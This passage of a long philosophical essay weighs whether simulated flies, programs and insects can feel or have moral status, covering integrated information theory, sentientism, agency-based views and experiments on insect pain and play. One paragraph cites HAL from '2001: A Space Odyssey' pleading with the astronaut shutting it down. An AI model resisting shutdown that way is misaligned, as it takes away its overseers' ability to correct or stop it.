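A program can calculate such a rhythm, but the processor running it contains no electrical pattern of that shape. Godfrey-Smith holds that the machine itself needs something physically like the rhythm to feel. It would need different hardware from today's computers, though he does not insist that it be alive or made of the same materials as a fly. He later became more pessimistic about building such a machine, arguing in *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation* that artificial hardware is unlikely to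 reproduce such rhythms.

Godfrey-Smith also rejects the idea of a perfect functional copy. Two systems can do roughly the same thing, but if a signal arrives a millisecond late in one of them, they differ slightly in function. He objects to the argument from gradual replacement for this reason, since each new part would change the organisation a little. Chalmers replied, much as Sandberg and Bostrom do, that a copy only has to keep its differences within the range of the brain's own noise. Godfrey-Smith answered that neurons also change how they respond each time they are active, so small differences build up. He may be right, but a living fly's brain changes from day to day as well, and nobody concludes that it stops feeling. To rule out a program that feels, he needs the brain's rhythms to matter in themselves, not only as one more difference in function.

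### What the commentators say

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general approach but disagrees with him about which biology matters. Godfrey-Smith thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely so heavily on prediction.

Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. An old analogue radio, for example, has continuous voltages, precise timing and electromagnetic fields. If such properties are what matter, a machine could have them without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material and the surprising abilities of very simple systems as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

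Self-production is harder to find outside living things, but *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* points out that biological naturalists don't always make clear why their favoured property matters. If metabolism matters because it leads an animal to regulate itself and avoid harm, a program that did the same would seem to have what matters. If metabolism matters for some other reason, we need to know why it should determine whether something feels.

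Seth can accept that the special properties of living matter may turn out to be patterns of organisation at a finer scale. But some functions, such as digesting food, are defined partly by the material involved, so a program can't perform them. He therefore disagrees with functionalists partly about how detailed a copy must be and partly about whether feeling is one of these functions.

Block has raised a different problem for Godfrey-Smith. Electric lights flicker at many frequencies, and we might expect this to disturb the brain's rhythms. Block asks why we don't notice more of an effect if those rhythms matter so much to experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

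Seth says that his case is "not watertight". He also argues that biological naturalism is no more speculative than the computational view, since everything we know to be conscious is alive. But everything we know to be conscious also has a complex nervous system, so we can't tell from these examples whether consciousness depends on being alive or on how the nervous system is organised. The biological arguments are a good reason to be unsure whether a program could feel, but not to be confident that it couldn't.

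### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a more definite conclusion, which doesn't depend on whether a system is alive. Its supporters start with features they think every experience has. For example, each experience is unified, so you don't see the left half of a room in one experience and the right half in another. They infer that the physical system behind an experience must also be unified, with parts that affect one another so closely that the system is more than a collection of separate pieces.

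To find out whether a system is a single thing, the theory's proponents work out how much information would be lost if the system were cut. Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's last position. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B will be on. If the wire from A to B is cut and B is set at random instead, the chance that B will be on falls from 1 to ½, a loss of log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Cutting the other wire also loses 1 bit. But if B copies A while A ignores B, there is no wire from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing. Under the theory, A and B are then two separate things.

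φ is roughly the loss from the least damaging cut. Where overlapping groups of parts could each count as a single thing, only the one with the highest φ does, and supporters call it a complex. A second quantity, Φ, adds up all the ways the parts of a complex, singly and together, affect one another. It measures how much experience there is, and the pattern of these effects determines what the experience is like. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that even a neuron that isn't firing contributes, because it is still part of the causal structure.

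This view separates experience from behaviour. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three small networks that respond identically and pass through equivalent sequences of internal states. Because their parts are connected differently, two of the networks each form a single complex, with different structures, while the third divides into two smaller complexes.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to a computer. They start with a small system of four logic gates, P, Q, R and S. Then they take a basic computer that stores a program in its memory, and program it to simulate the four gates. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) summarises the comparison:

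- The four gates form a single complex, with φ above zero and a structure of many causes and effects.
- The computer has 117 gates and does everything that the four gates do, but its φ as a whole is zero.
- Some parts of the computer, such as its clock and memory registers, form complexes of their own. These are trivial, and they would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

The difference comes from how the machine is built. In the original system, the gates act on one another directly, while the computer stores their states in memory and uses general-purpose circuits to compute the next ones. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) explains that computers are poorly suited to high Φ because they are highly modular and their signals typically flow forward without returning. According to Findlay and colleagues, the result holds whatever the simulated system does, and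 a computer might simulate even the neurons of a human brain without having the person's experience.

*Consciousness* (2014) compares this with mass, since simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. The comparison resembles Searle's storm, but the theory also explains why feeling should be like mass and identifies what to look for in the physical computer.

Tononi and Koch (2015) expect consciousness to be common among living organisms and possible in some very simple systems. A living worm could therefore feel something, because its neurons act on one another in loops. Nobody can check this by testing every way to divide its 302 neurons into two groups, because there are more than 10<sup>90</sup> of them. The same worm simulated on a laptop would not feel anything as a worm. If the theory is right, ending the simulation of a fly would not end anybody's experience,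 and any faint experience the computer's clock might have would continue afterward.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the theory implies that the wrong things are conscious. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he discusses a plain two-dimensional grid of simple parts. According to the theory, the grid is conscious but a single line of those parts is not. Tononi accepts this. Aaronson admires his consistency but suggests that such a strange result should make us re-examine the reasons for believing the theory. If those reasons are weak, they also give little support to the theory's conclusion about simulated worms.

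### What difference the hardware makes

These views often agree about an ordinary laptop but disagree about other machines. The table shows what each implies about a living worm, the surgeon's worm with a chip in place of each neuron, and a faithful program.

| | Living worm | One chip per neuron, connected like the worm | Faithful program on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Feels if it has the right organisation | Same as the living worm | Same as the living worm |
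| Seth | Might feel, but being alive is not enough | Probably feels nothing unless the machine is in some sense alive | Probably feels nothing |
| Godfrey-Smith | Unsure about roundworms | Might feel if the chips also produce brain-like rhythms | Feels nothing |
| Integrated information theory | Feels if its neurons form a complex | Much the same as the living worm if the physical causes match | Feels nothing as a worm |

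*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that, according to the theory, an artificial brain whose causal structure was very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. This makes neuromorphic hardware, which engineers design to work more like a nervous system, an important case. Under the theory, whether such hardware could be conscious depends on whether the parts that stand for neurons physically act on one another as neurons do. They may not, because a neuromorphic chip may still use one circuit to update many model neurons in turn.

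If the theory is right, merging the worm's 302 chips into one processor would at some point break up its experience. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) argues that the theory can neither avoid Chalmers's objection to such unnoticed changes nor accept it, though the objection has less force for a worm than for a person.

### What evidence could decide between them

A lifelike simulated worm would not show which of these views is right, because supporters of each can expect a good simulation to wriggle like a real worm. The evidence has to come from living brains, ideally those of people, who can tell us what they feel.

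Seth suggests a useful measurement. Someone who knows the state of a program on a working computer can predict what it will do next without knowing the voltages in the chips. Researchers could test whether the same is true of a worm's neurons by recording them and checking whether information about each cell's chemistry and energy supply improved predictions of their activity. If it didn't, the claim that a neuron's work is inseparable from its metabolism would look much weaker. If it did, functionalists would have to accept that a faithful copy needs more detail, but they could still say that a detailed enough program would feel.

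To test Godfrey-Smith's view, an experimenter could change the rhythms in a volunteer's brain while disturbing the firing of individual neurons as little as possible. If a large change in the rhythms left the volunteer's experience the same, that would be evidence against the view. A report of changed experience would support the view, but not decisively. To report a change, the volunteer would have to say something different, so the neurons that control speech would have to fire differently, and functionalists could explain the new experience by that difference.

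Integrated information theory makes the stranger prediction that disabling some silent neurons could immediately change a person's experience, even if every other neuron carried on exactly as before. The person couldn't report the change at that moment, because the same neurons would still be producing the same words. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses a general form of this objection: if removing a mechanism would leave all of a system's outward responses unchanged, we don't need that mechanism to explain any of our evidence about consciousness.

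Supporters can reply that we should test the theory where its predictions can be checked and, if it passes, trust it about machines. For example, they say people remain conscious after losing much of the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, because its circuits are too separate to form a large complex. But a functionalist can say that those circuits perform the wrong kind of function. In living brains, circuits that are connected differently usually also function differently, so it is hard to find a case that favours one explanation over the other. A computer simulation could reproduce a brain's functions without its physical connections, but we have no agreed way to tell whether the simulation feels anything.

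## The view that something can be wronged without feeling anything

The lack of an agreed test for feeling would matter less if a being could have moral status without feeling anything. In *Agential value*, Delon suggests that we could make progress on doubtful cases by asking whether the being is an agent, while leaving open whether it feels.

Most writers on animal ethics instead hold sentientism, which Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, describes as the idea that all and only sentient systems deserve moral concern. Critics of sentientism deny that sentience is necessary for moral status, though few people in this debate deny that it is enough.

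### The argument for sentientism

Delon sets out the main argument before rejecting it:

1. Moral status protects a being's interests, so a being has it only if its life can go well or badly.
2. A life can go well or badly only from the point of view of whoever is living it.
3. Only beings that feel have a point of view.

He contrasts a cat with a machine that dispenses cat food. If the machine jams, the cat goes hungry and the owner has to repair the machine, but according to this argument nothing bad has happened to the machine itself.

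Basl (2014), in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, thinks that conscious beings have interests because they can have attitudes to their experiences, such as liking or hating them. He thinks that seeing colours without reacting to them would not be enough to give a being such interests, and neither would having the sensation we call pain without being able to mind it.

Chalmers doesn't think a being must be able to feel pleasure or distress to have moral status. Delon cites Chalmers's example of "Vulcans", named after the unemotional species in Star Trek, who are conscious and have plans but never feel good or bad. Chalmers thinks it would be wrong to kill one. If he is right, a being can have moral status without being sentient in the narrow sense, though it might still have to be conscious.

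The second step of the argument is also open to question. Basl describes two men whose experiences are identical, but one man's wife is secretly unfaithful and he will never find out. Many people think his life is worse. However, the deceived husband can feel and care about things, and Basl doubts that living a lie could be bad for a being with no attitudes at all. The example shows that a person can be harmed without feeling it, but a sentientist can still hold that only beings capable of feeling can be harmed.

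### Living things and evolved programs

Pouring acid on a maple tree seems bad for the tree, whether or not it feels anything. A sentientist might answer that it is bad only for people who like maples. But Basl points out that gardeners find weedkiller useful because it is bad for weeds, even though nobody wants the weeds to do well.

Biocentrists conclude that every living thing has a good of its own and deserves moral consideration. Kenneth Goodpaster defended this view in 1978. He suggested that pain is one way some organisms protect their lives, so it would be odd to care about pain but not the life it protects. Paul Taylor developed a full theory of life-centred ethics in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981). According to the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)*, he thought that all organisms have equal worth, and that a bulldozer harms a tree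 by crushing its roots, without causing it pain.

One objection is that cars need oil just as trees need water, and guided missiles pursue targets. Taylor replied that a car's need for oil is really its owner's need. Basl thinks this reply fails. Farmers plant corn because they want it, but a drought would be bad for the corn even if they had abandoned the field. A parent's ambitions may explain why a child wants a certain career, but a promotion still benefits the child. Basl concludes that if organisms without feelings have interests, machines do too, but he does not claim that either has interests.

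Basl bases these interests on functions. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because our ancestors' hearts helped them survive by pumping blood. Natural selection gives an organism's parts their functions in this way, and whatever helps the parts perform those functions is in the organism's interest. A designer's intentions can also give a machine's parts functions, and so give the machine interests.

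Evolved programs are a harder case for Taylor than cars because they get their functions from selection. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, the forerunner of Avida, and started it with one hand-written, self-copying program of 80 instructions. When its descendants filled the computer's memory, a routine called the reaper removed old and faulty ones. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved that had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Avida gives each program its own memory, and experimenters can give extra processor time to programs that carry out logical operations.

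The first program in Tierra could copy itself because Ray wrote it that way. If a distant descendant copies itself faster, that is because slower programs left fewer copies. Basl also uses selection to explain the function of a heart. A car needs oil because its driver needs the car to run, but nobody outside Tierra needs the program to copy itself faster. So if a mindless organism has a good of its own, the program seems to have one too.

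A biocentrist can still deny that the program is alive. A bacterium takes in food, repairs itself and maintains its membrane, whereas a program in Tierra relies on the computer to maintain it. Ray thought his programs were a form of life because they reproduced and evolved. Biologists have no agreed definition of life, but the program's moral status may not depend on whether it counts as alive. If a tree has moral status because its parts serve ends of its own, a biocentrist needs to explain why a program whose parts do the same has none.

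The wiring-based flies did not evolve inside a computer, so it is less clear what would be good for them. A living fly's feeding circuit evolved to get the fly fed, but a programmer copied the circuit so that people could study it or play with it. If the copy keeps the original function, finding simulated sugar is good for the model fly. If its function instead depends on what the programmer wanted, the model is doing well whenever it behaves as a real fly would, even if it is starving. A model that researchers built to study seizures would be working properly when it had one. Closing the browser window wouldn't interfere with this second kind of function either, because the programmer expected users to close it.

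### Desires that nobody feels

Other critics of sentientism care about what a being wants or tries to do. The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends such a view in *How to Count Animals, more or less*. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) reports that he defines agency as having preferences and desires and acting on them. Kagan's definition of a desire doesn't mention feeling; it is roughly a disposition to act in ways one believes tend to bring about a particular state of affairs.

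Brouwer and van der Deijl take Kagan to mean that agency alone determines whether a being counts morally. Sebo (2019) reads him as saying that either agency or sentience is enough. An animal that can feel pain but has no desires would count only on Sebo's reading.

Kagan's example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks turning HAL off forever would wrong it, even if it felt nothing. But HAL is a poor test of our intuitions, because in the film it pleads with the astronaut who is shutting it down and says it is afraid. Viewers who think HAL is being wronged may be responding to its apparent fear.

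A better argument starts from the idea that our lives go well when we get what we want. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, point out that satisfying a desire might benefit someone who never experiences the result. Suppose a novelist wants people to read her last book, and they do so only after her death. If this is good for her, it isn't because of how anything feels to her. It might then be arbitrary to say that only beings who can feel benefit from getting what they want. But the novelist could feel when she formed the desire, so a sentientist can treat her case like the deceived husband's.

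Delon adds that exercising agency, for example by exploring or playing, can be good in itself for an agent. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen instead considers whether autonomy could give something moral status without consciousness. A simulated fly is less likely to qualify on this basis, because autonomy usually involves governing one's life by one's own values.

Long and colleagues describe several levels of agency that might be enough for moral status. The most basic is intentional agency, in which a being's behaviour comes from a combination of states that represent how things are, how they ought to be and what to do. More demanding kinds require a being to reflect on its own desires or judge whether its actions are justified. Only intentional agency seems a realistic possibility for a fly.

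### What counts as having a goal

A thermostat has a thermometer reading, a temperature setting and a switch. These look rather like a belief, a desire and an action, and Dennett was willing to say that it has simple beliefs and desires. Brouwer and van der Deijl argue that Kagan's definition would give moral status to thermostats, and also to moss, which grows away from the sun, and they think this is clearly wrong. Kagan told them that he could require more complex representations and more varied responses to circumstances, but they doubt that he could set that threshold in a principled way.

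One could draw the line at systems that can combine their beliefs and goals in different ways. If you believe there is cake in the kitchen, you can use that belief to get some, to avoid temptation or to feed a guest. A thermostat can use its reading only to control the heater, so if the heater breaks, the thermostat can't try closing a window.

As the bacterium *E. coli* swims, it compares the current concentration of food with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and changes direction less often if the concentration is rising. It also adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors so that it can detect changes at both low and high concentrations. But the comparison directly controls how it swims, and the bacterium has no record of where food is that it could use for anything else. Biocentrists hold that it has a good of its own, but it probably has no desires.

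Whether a program that steers away from damage has a goal depends on how it does so. The simplest version turns around whenever a damage counter goes up. It has no more of a goal than a thermostat does. A second version learns from each collision which sights come before damage, and avoids them. A third builds a map of the hazards, which it can use to find a detour or to accept minor damage to reach a nearby charger when its battery is low. The third program has a reasonable claim to intentional agency, since the same map can serve different goals. Long and colleagues mention MuZero, a real program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan.

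Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, propose a test that could separate the first two versions. (The first author is Brett Kagan, not Shelly Kagan.) They begin with systems that only rescale their input I and add some noise ε:

R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t).

Here R is the output, and the scaling factor α does not depend on the input. More complex systems apply a transformation T that can filter or reshape the input:

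R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).

They argue that a system can be an agent only if its own activity also changes T. Thermostats and the program with one rule fail this test, while the program that learns passes. They do not claim that passing is enough for agency, and they do not discuss moral status.

However, the result depends on how we describe the program. When a program learns, its connection strengths change, but the rule for changing them usually stays the same. If we count the strengths as part of the program's current state, it follows one fixed rule. A programmer could also freeze the strengths after training. The program would then fail the test, even though it still avoided everything it had learned to avoid. It is hard to believe that freezing the strengths would end its moral status.

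The same questions apply to a model fly. Neuroscientists have found neurons in living flies that track which way the fly is facing, others that represent the direction of its goal, and others that compare the two and steer the fly. A thermostat also compares a reading with a target, but a fly can change its target and reach it in different ways. A model fly guided by copies of these circuits therefore has a better claim to a simple desire than a thermostat does. But if a hand-written rule turns the model towards the food, its claim is no better than that of the program with one rule, however much of the fly's wiring is also simulated. An ordinary game-playing program that plans ahead might then have a stronger claim to moral status than a virtual fly that people feel sorry for.

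Brouwer and van der Deijl would not think the planning program matters morally either, because they think that caring about something, in the morally relevant sense, involves an experience of caring. Kagan imagines robots from another planet that express deep concern for their offspring but feel nothing, and he thinks they should count morally. Brouwer and van der Deijl suggest that anyone moved by such a robot's plea has been fooled. A more flexible planner is better at achieving its aims, but this doesn't explain why failure would be bad *for it*. Defenders of unfelt desires can answer that failure is bad for it because it has the desire, but a sentientist has no reason to accept this.

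### Whether these views protect too much

If all living things have equal worth, boiling a pan of pond water kills many beings that matter as much as we do. If machines have interests too, scrapping an old car harms the car. Many people think a view with these results must be wrong.

Some critics of sentientism reply that moral status comes in degrees. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* arranges it as a pyramid, with moral agents at the top and sentient beings that are not moral agents below them. Beings that have a good of their own but feel nothing are lower still and have minimal status. Shelly Kagan also thinks that beings can count to different degrees, depending on their psychological capacities.

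Things with little moral weight can still matter in large numbers, as with the tiny weights Tomasik gave simple programs. Suppose an Avida experiment runs 3,000 programs at a time and the whole population is replaced 10,000 times, for a total of 30 million deaths. If each death mattered a millionth as much as a mouse's, the experiment would be as bad as killing 30 mice.

Basl avoids this by giving priority to psychological interests, which depend on attitudes such as desires. He argues that these always outweigh any number of interests based only on function. In one of his examples, a person has an operation to avoid having children. The operation frustrates a biological function, but the person's wishes matter more. This example is weak because the function and the wishes belong to the same person, and people may have a special right to decide about their own bodies. In his other example,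 which avoids that problem, biologists grow a million trees and destroy them to learn about the origins of plant life. Basl thinks this would be permissible if it had no other bad effects, though he admits he has little to say to someone who disagrees.

He limits the priority to "legitimate" psychological interests, so it might still be wrong to destroy a machine for no good reason. He thinks such cases are rare and usually wrong for other reasons too. If he is right, someone who closes the program running a model fly to save her laptop's battery has done nothing wrong unless the fly has psychological interests of its own.

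## Whether insects feel: the evidence and the sceptics

A copy of a fly is more likely to have psychological interests if living flies have them. Insects can't say when something hurts, as people can, so researchers have to judge from behaviour and anatomy whether a fly feels anything.

Detecting damage is different from feeling pain. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) describe pain as an unpleasant experience and nociception as the unconscious process of detecting and avoiding harmful stimuli. Someone who touches a hot pan usually pulls their hand away before it starts to hurt. A fly that jumps off a hot surface might be reacting to the heat without feeling any pain.

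Researchers therefore look for markers of pain, which are behaviours or nervous system features that accompany felt pain in people and that a simple reflex would not explain. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes to the Welfare* describes one way to choose them. A reflex stops damage as it happens, so a good marker is something pain would add, such as guarding a wound while it heals.

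In 2021 the philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues proposed eight criteria in a report on octopuses and crabs for the British government:

- The animal has nociceptors, the nerve cells that detect damage.
- Parts of its brain combine information from different sources.
- Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those parts.
- Painkillers or anaesthetics change its responses to harm.
- It weighs harm against benefits.
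- It tends or guards its wounds.
- It learns to avoid what harmed it.
- It seeks out painkillers when injured.

A 2022 review led by the biologist Matilda Gibbons found that adult flies and cockroaches met six of the eight criteria. Under the framework, five or six count as strong evidence, but the total is only a rough guide. For example, having nociceptors is weaker evidence than tending a wound, because even the simplest reflex needs them.

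### Heat, wounds and morphine

An animal makes a motivational trade-off when it flexibly weighs a harm against a benefit. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of whether bees would put up with heat for sweeter food. The researchers offered each bee four feeders. Two were marked with one colour and held a 40% sugar solution. The other two were marked with a different colour and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. After the bees had fed from all four at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to 55°C.

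When all four feeders held the same solution, bees made half their feeding visits to one pair while it was cool, but only 30% once it was hot. The weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more willing bees were to feed from the hot ones. The statistical evidence for this trade-off was modest (P = 0.039, from 32 bees). Every bee also went through the unheated stage first, so some may have kept visiting the sweeter feeders partly out of habit.

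By the end of the experiment the bees seldom landed on a feeder without feeding, which suggests that they were choosing by colour or position before they touched anything. A reflex in the leg can't explain that, because the choice depended on memories in the brain. But a very simple rule could produce the same general pattern. Suppose a bee's chance of choosing a hot feeder is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(0.1d − h)</sup>),

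where d is how many percentage points more sugar the hot feeder offers and h is a penalty for heat. The 0.1 is made up for illustration. If h is 0.85, switching on the heat lowers p from 50% to 30% when the feeders are equally sweet, but only from 95% to 90% when the hot one has 30 points more sugar. Nothing in the formula has to feel anything. Gibbons and colleagues accept that their result is consistent with pain but does not prove it.

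Injured insects often behave as if nothing hurt. In an influential 1984 review, Craig Eisemann and colleagues pointed out that insects keep walking on crushed legs, and that a locust may keep eating while a mantis eats it. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* noted in 2017 that nobody had reported a bee persistently grooming an injury. A 2024 study, *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, found that bees touched on one antenna with a hot probe briefly groomed that antenna more than the other. Bees, ants and wasps now meet five of the eight criteria instead of four. Briefly grooming an antenna is still much less than limping for a week, as an injured dog might, but an insect with five good legs may have little reason to limp.

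The 2017 honeybee study also tested whether injured bees would treat themselves with morphine. The researchers put a clip on a bee's leg or amputated part of the leg, then offered the bee plain sugar solution and sugar solution containing morphine. Injured bees did not drink proportionally more of the morphine solution than uninjured bees did. This is weak evidence against pain in bees, because insects may lack the receptors that morphine acts on in people. A fairer test would use a drug shown to reduce bees' responses to injury.

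### States that outlast the threat

According to Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, William Gibson and his colleagues passed a dark paddle over flies to imitate a predator overhead. The flies froze, jumped or became more active, and each response increased with the number of passes. Hungry flies left their food and ran around for several seconds before returning. The team's scientific paper, *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state* (2015), reports that the flies stayed away longer after more passes.

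The paper models this with a quantity that each shadow raises and that then leaks away, much like the charge in a model neuron. A simple version is

A(t+1) = 0.9A(t) + s(t),

where A is the fly's level of alarm, t counts seconds, and s is the number of shadows that have just passed. If a fly returns to its food once A drops below 0.5, it stays away for 7 seconds after one shadow and 22 seconds after five in quick succession. A programmer could give a virtual fly this behaviour with a single line of code.

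That doesn't show that real flies feel nothing. Human fear also builds up and fades, and people would still feel it even if an equation described it. Gibson's team was studying what it calls emotion primitives, general features of emotional states that may or may not come with feelings. Gibson told Caltech that the work could not determine whether flies have feelings.

A serious injury can make fruit flies respond more readily to heat for weeks. For *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization* (2019), Khuong, Wang and colleagues amputated the right middle leg of fruit flies and later tested them on a hot plate, with nine batches of ten flies per condition. Uninjured flies mostly ignored a surface at 38°C and jumped to escape one at 42°C. Five days after losing a leg, flies also jumped at 38°C, and they still did so at three weeks.

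The researchers traced the change to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Inhibitory neurons there normally damp down responses to harm, and signals from the injured leg had killed about 40% of them in one part of the cord. When the team kept these neurons alive, the flies did not become hypersensitive. Some rodents with chronic pain after nerve damage similarly lose inhibitory neurons. In 2026, *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* reported hypersensitivity to heat after leg amputation, using an adapted version of the method, so this is one of the better-supported results.

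Its bearing on feeling is less clear, because the flies lost inhibitory neurons in the cord but not in the brain. Khuong and colleagues found that flies without heads didn't try to escape when a leg was stimulated, so the response was more than a local reflex. But much of what a brain does is unconscious. *Descending control of nociception in insects?* notes that we don't know whether an insect's brain can adjust this kind of sensitization, as a mammal's can.

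Other experiments test for something like mood. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, describe bumblebees that learned to find sugar at a blue target and none at a green one. The bees then approached an intermediate turquoise target faster if they had just had an unexpected drop of sugar, much as people in a good mood are more optimistic about uncertain things. However, *Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests that the sugar only increased the bees' appetite for more. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is itself a mental state, and that recent work still favours an emotion-like bias over motivation or attention. But either kind of state could affect an animal's choices without the animal feeling it.

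Learned helplessness can be a misleading marker of feeling. Flies that get shocks whatever they do eventually stop trying to escape, which looks like despair. But Chittka and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have produced the same effect in headless cockroaches and in rats with severed spines. They think the response to antidepressants is a better guide, since these drugs are unlikely to help an animal whose brain is disconnected. *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* describes flies that walked less and lost interest in sweet tastes after prolonged shaking, though they still moved towards light as usual. Their brains had less serotonin and dopamine, and antidepressants could reverse the changes. This links the state to the brain, but a drug can change brain chemistry without changing any feeling.

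### Bees with balls and flies on carousels

Most research on insect feeling concerns pain, but play might show that insects can also enjoy themselves. If they can, an early death could deprive them of further enjoyment.

Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, gave 45 bees from one colony a clear path from their nest to food, with nine small wooden balls that could roll on one side and nine stuck to the floor on the other. Over 18 days, for three hours a day, the bees rolled balls 910 times, including 117 times by one bee. The balls never produced food, and the bees didn't try to feed from them or mate with them. Young bees rolled balls more than older ones, just as young mammals play more than older ones.

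A further experiment tested whether ball-rolling was rewarding. The team let 42 bees explore a yellow chamber and a blue one, only one of which contained balls, and later let them choose between the two when both were empty. Bees were more likely to pick the colour that had been paired with balls (P = 0.026), although they preferred yellow overall. Something about the balls therefore encouraged them to return, which could have been pleasure or an unfelt drive that gives young bees practice at handling objects before they handle flowers.

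Fruit flies also show behaviour that looks like play. Triphan, Ferreira and Huetteroth (2025), in *Play-like behavior exhibited by the vinegar fly Drosophila melanogaster*, put flies in an arena with a tiny spinning carousel. The team filmed 190 flies, one at a time, for 3 to 14 days each (Leipzig University, 2025). Many flies avoided the carousel, but some visited it repeatedly and stayed for long periods. When two carousels took turns spinning, flies followed the movement from one to the other, so they were probably not just resting there. Triphan and colleagues suggest that being spun helps a fly learn to tell its own movements from those imposed on it. As with the bees, that benefit could explain the behaviour whether or not the flies enjoy it.

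Another fly experiment gave the opposite result to the one with bumblebees. *Fruit Flies Can Be Guided to Interact With a Ball*, a 2025 paper listed by Harvard University, found that flies learn to prefer balls that don't move. According to Harvard, the preference weakened when researchers silenced certain neurons in the central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain. Flies and bees may like different things, but the contrast is still a reason not to assume that an insect interacting with a ball is playing as a puppy does.

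Lars Chittka's laboratory in London produced the heated-feeder, ball-rolling and hot-antenna results. Repeating those experiments independently, with more bees, would be more useful than testing for a new marker.

### Barron and Klein's argument from the insect brain

The structure of the brain might help settle the question if behaviour can't. In 2016 the neuroscientist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have experiences because their brains serve the same function as the parts of our brains that make us conscious.

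They began with a theory of the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who thinks that the basis of experience is the midbrain, which lies beneath the cortex. The midbrain combines information about an animal's surroundings, the position of its body and its current needs to select the animal's next action. Merker's evidence includes children born with almost no cortex, some of whom smile, cry and respond to familiar people. In his view, the midbrain makes experience possible and the cortex adds to what we experience.

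Barron and Klein claimed that the insect brain has structures that do the same job. The neurons that steer a fly towards its goal are in the central complex, and other regions supply memories and information about needs such as hunger. An insect therefore has a single model of itself in its surroundings, which it can use to head for food it can't see if it is hungry enough. The jewel wasp's sting illustrates what these brain regions do. After the wasp stings a cockroach in the brain, the cockroach can still walk but hardly ever starts walking by itself, and the wasp leads it away by an antenna.

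The argument can be put in three steps:

1. In vertebrates, the midbrain's combined model of the animal and its surroundings is enough for experience.
2. Insect brains produce a model of the same kind.
3. So insects have experiences.

The second step is plausible, though people disagree about how unified the insect's model is. The first step is much more controversial, because most scientists who study human consciousness think that the cortex, alone or with the thalamus, is essential to it. Children who lack almost all of their cortex often still have some, and their smiles might not mean that they feel happy. The biologist Shelley Adamo replied to Barron and Klein that they had redefined consciousness instead of explaining it. Even a robot vacuum cleaner keeps a map of a room with its own position marked, and returns to its charger when its battery runs low.

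Barron and Klein's conclusion is also about experience in general. To show that insects are sentient in the narrow sense, they would have to show that an insect's hunger or injury feels bad as well as influencing its choices.

### The New York Declaration and Birch's reasons for caution

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. It states that there is "at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience" in all vertebrates and in "many invertebrates (including, at minimum, cephalopod mollusks, decapod crustaceans, and insects)". It makes a stronger claim for mammals and birds, stating that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in them.

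A person could sign the declaration and still think that insects probably aren't conscious, though newspapers often reported it as a finding that they are. The declaration doesn't mention pain in insects. Its main practical claim is that when there is a realistic possibility that an animal has experiences, ignoring it in decisions that affect the animal would be irresponsible.

Birch, who helped organise the declaration, gives a fuller argument in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help us decide on precautions. He thinks insects qualify because some reasonable experts hold Merker's theory, or something like it, which suggests that insects feel, and because experiments like those on bees and flies have found several of the markers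 we would expect if it were true.

Neither reason requires anyone to accept Merker's theory. Someone who gave it a 20% chance of being right could still agree with Birch, because an unlikely harm can be worth guarding against. Birch's case is weakest when it extends to insects in general, because researchers have tested only a few of the about one million named species in any depth.

### The case against insect feeling

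Adamo gives the most detailed version of the argument that markers can occur without feeling. A robot that maps hazards and risks minor damage to recharge its battery shows several markers, but few people think it suffers. If these behaviours don't show feeling in a robot, she argues, they are poor evidence of it in an insect.

Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they can see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can point to objects there much more accurately than chance. This condition, known as blindsight, shows that information can guide a fairly complex action without any experience that the person can report. Information might likewise guide everything a bee does without the bee experiencing anything.

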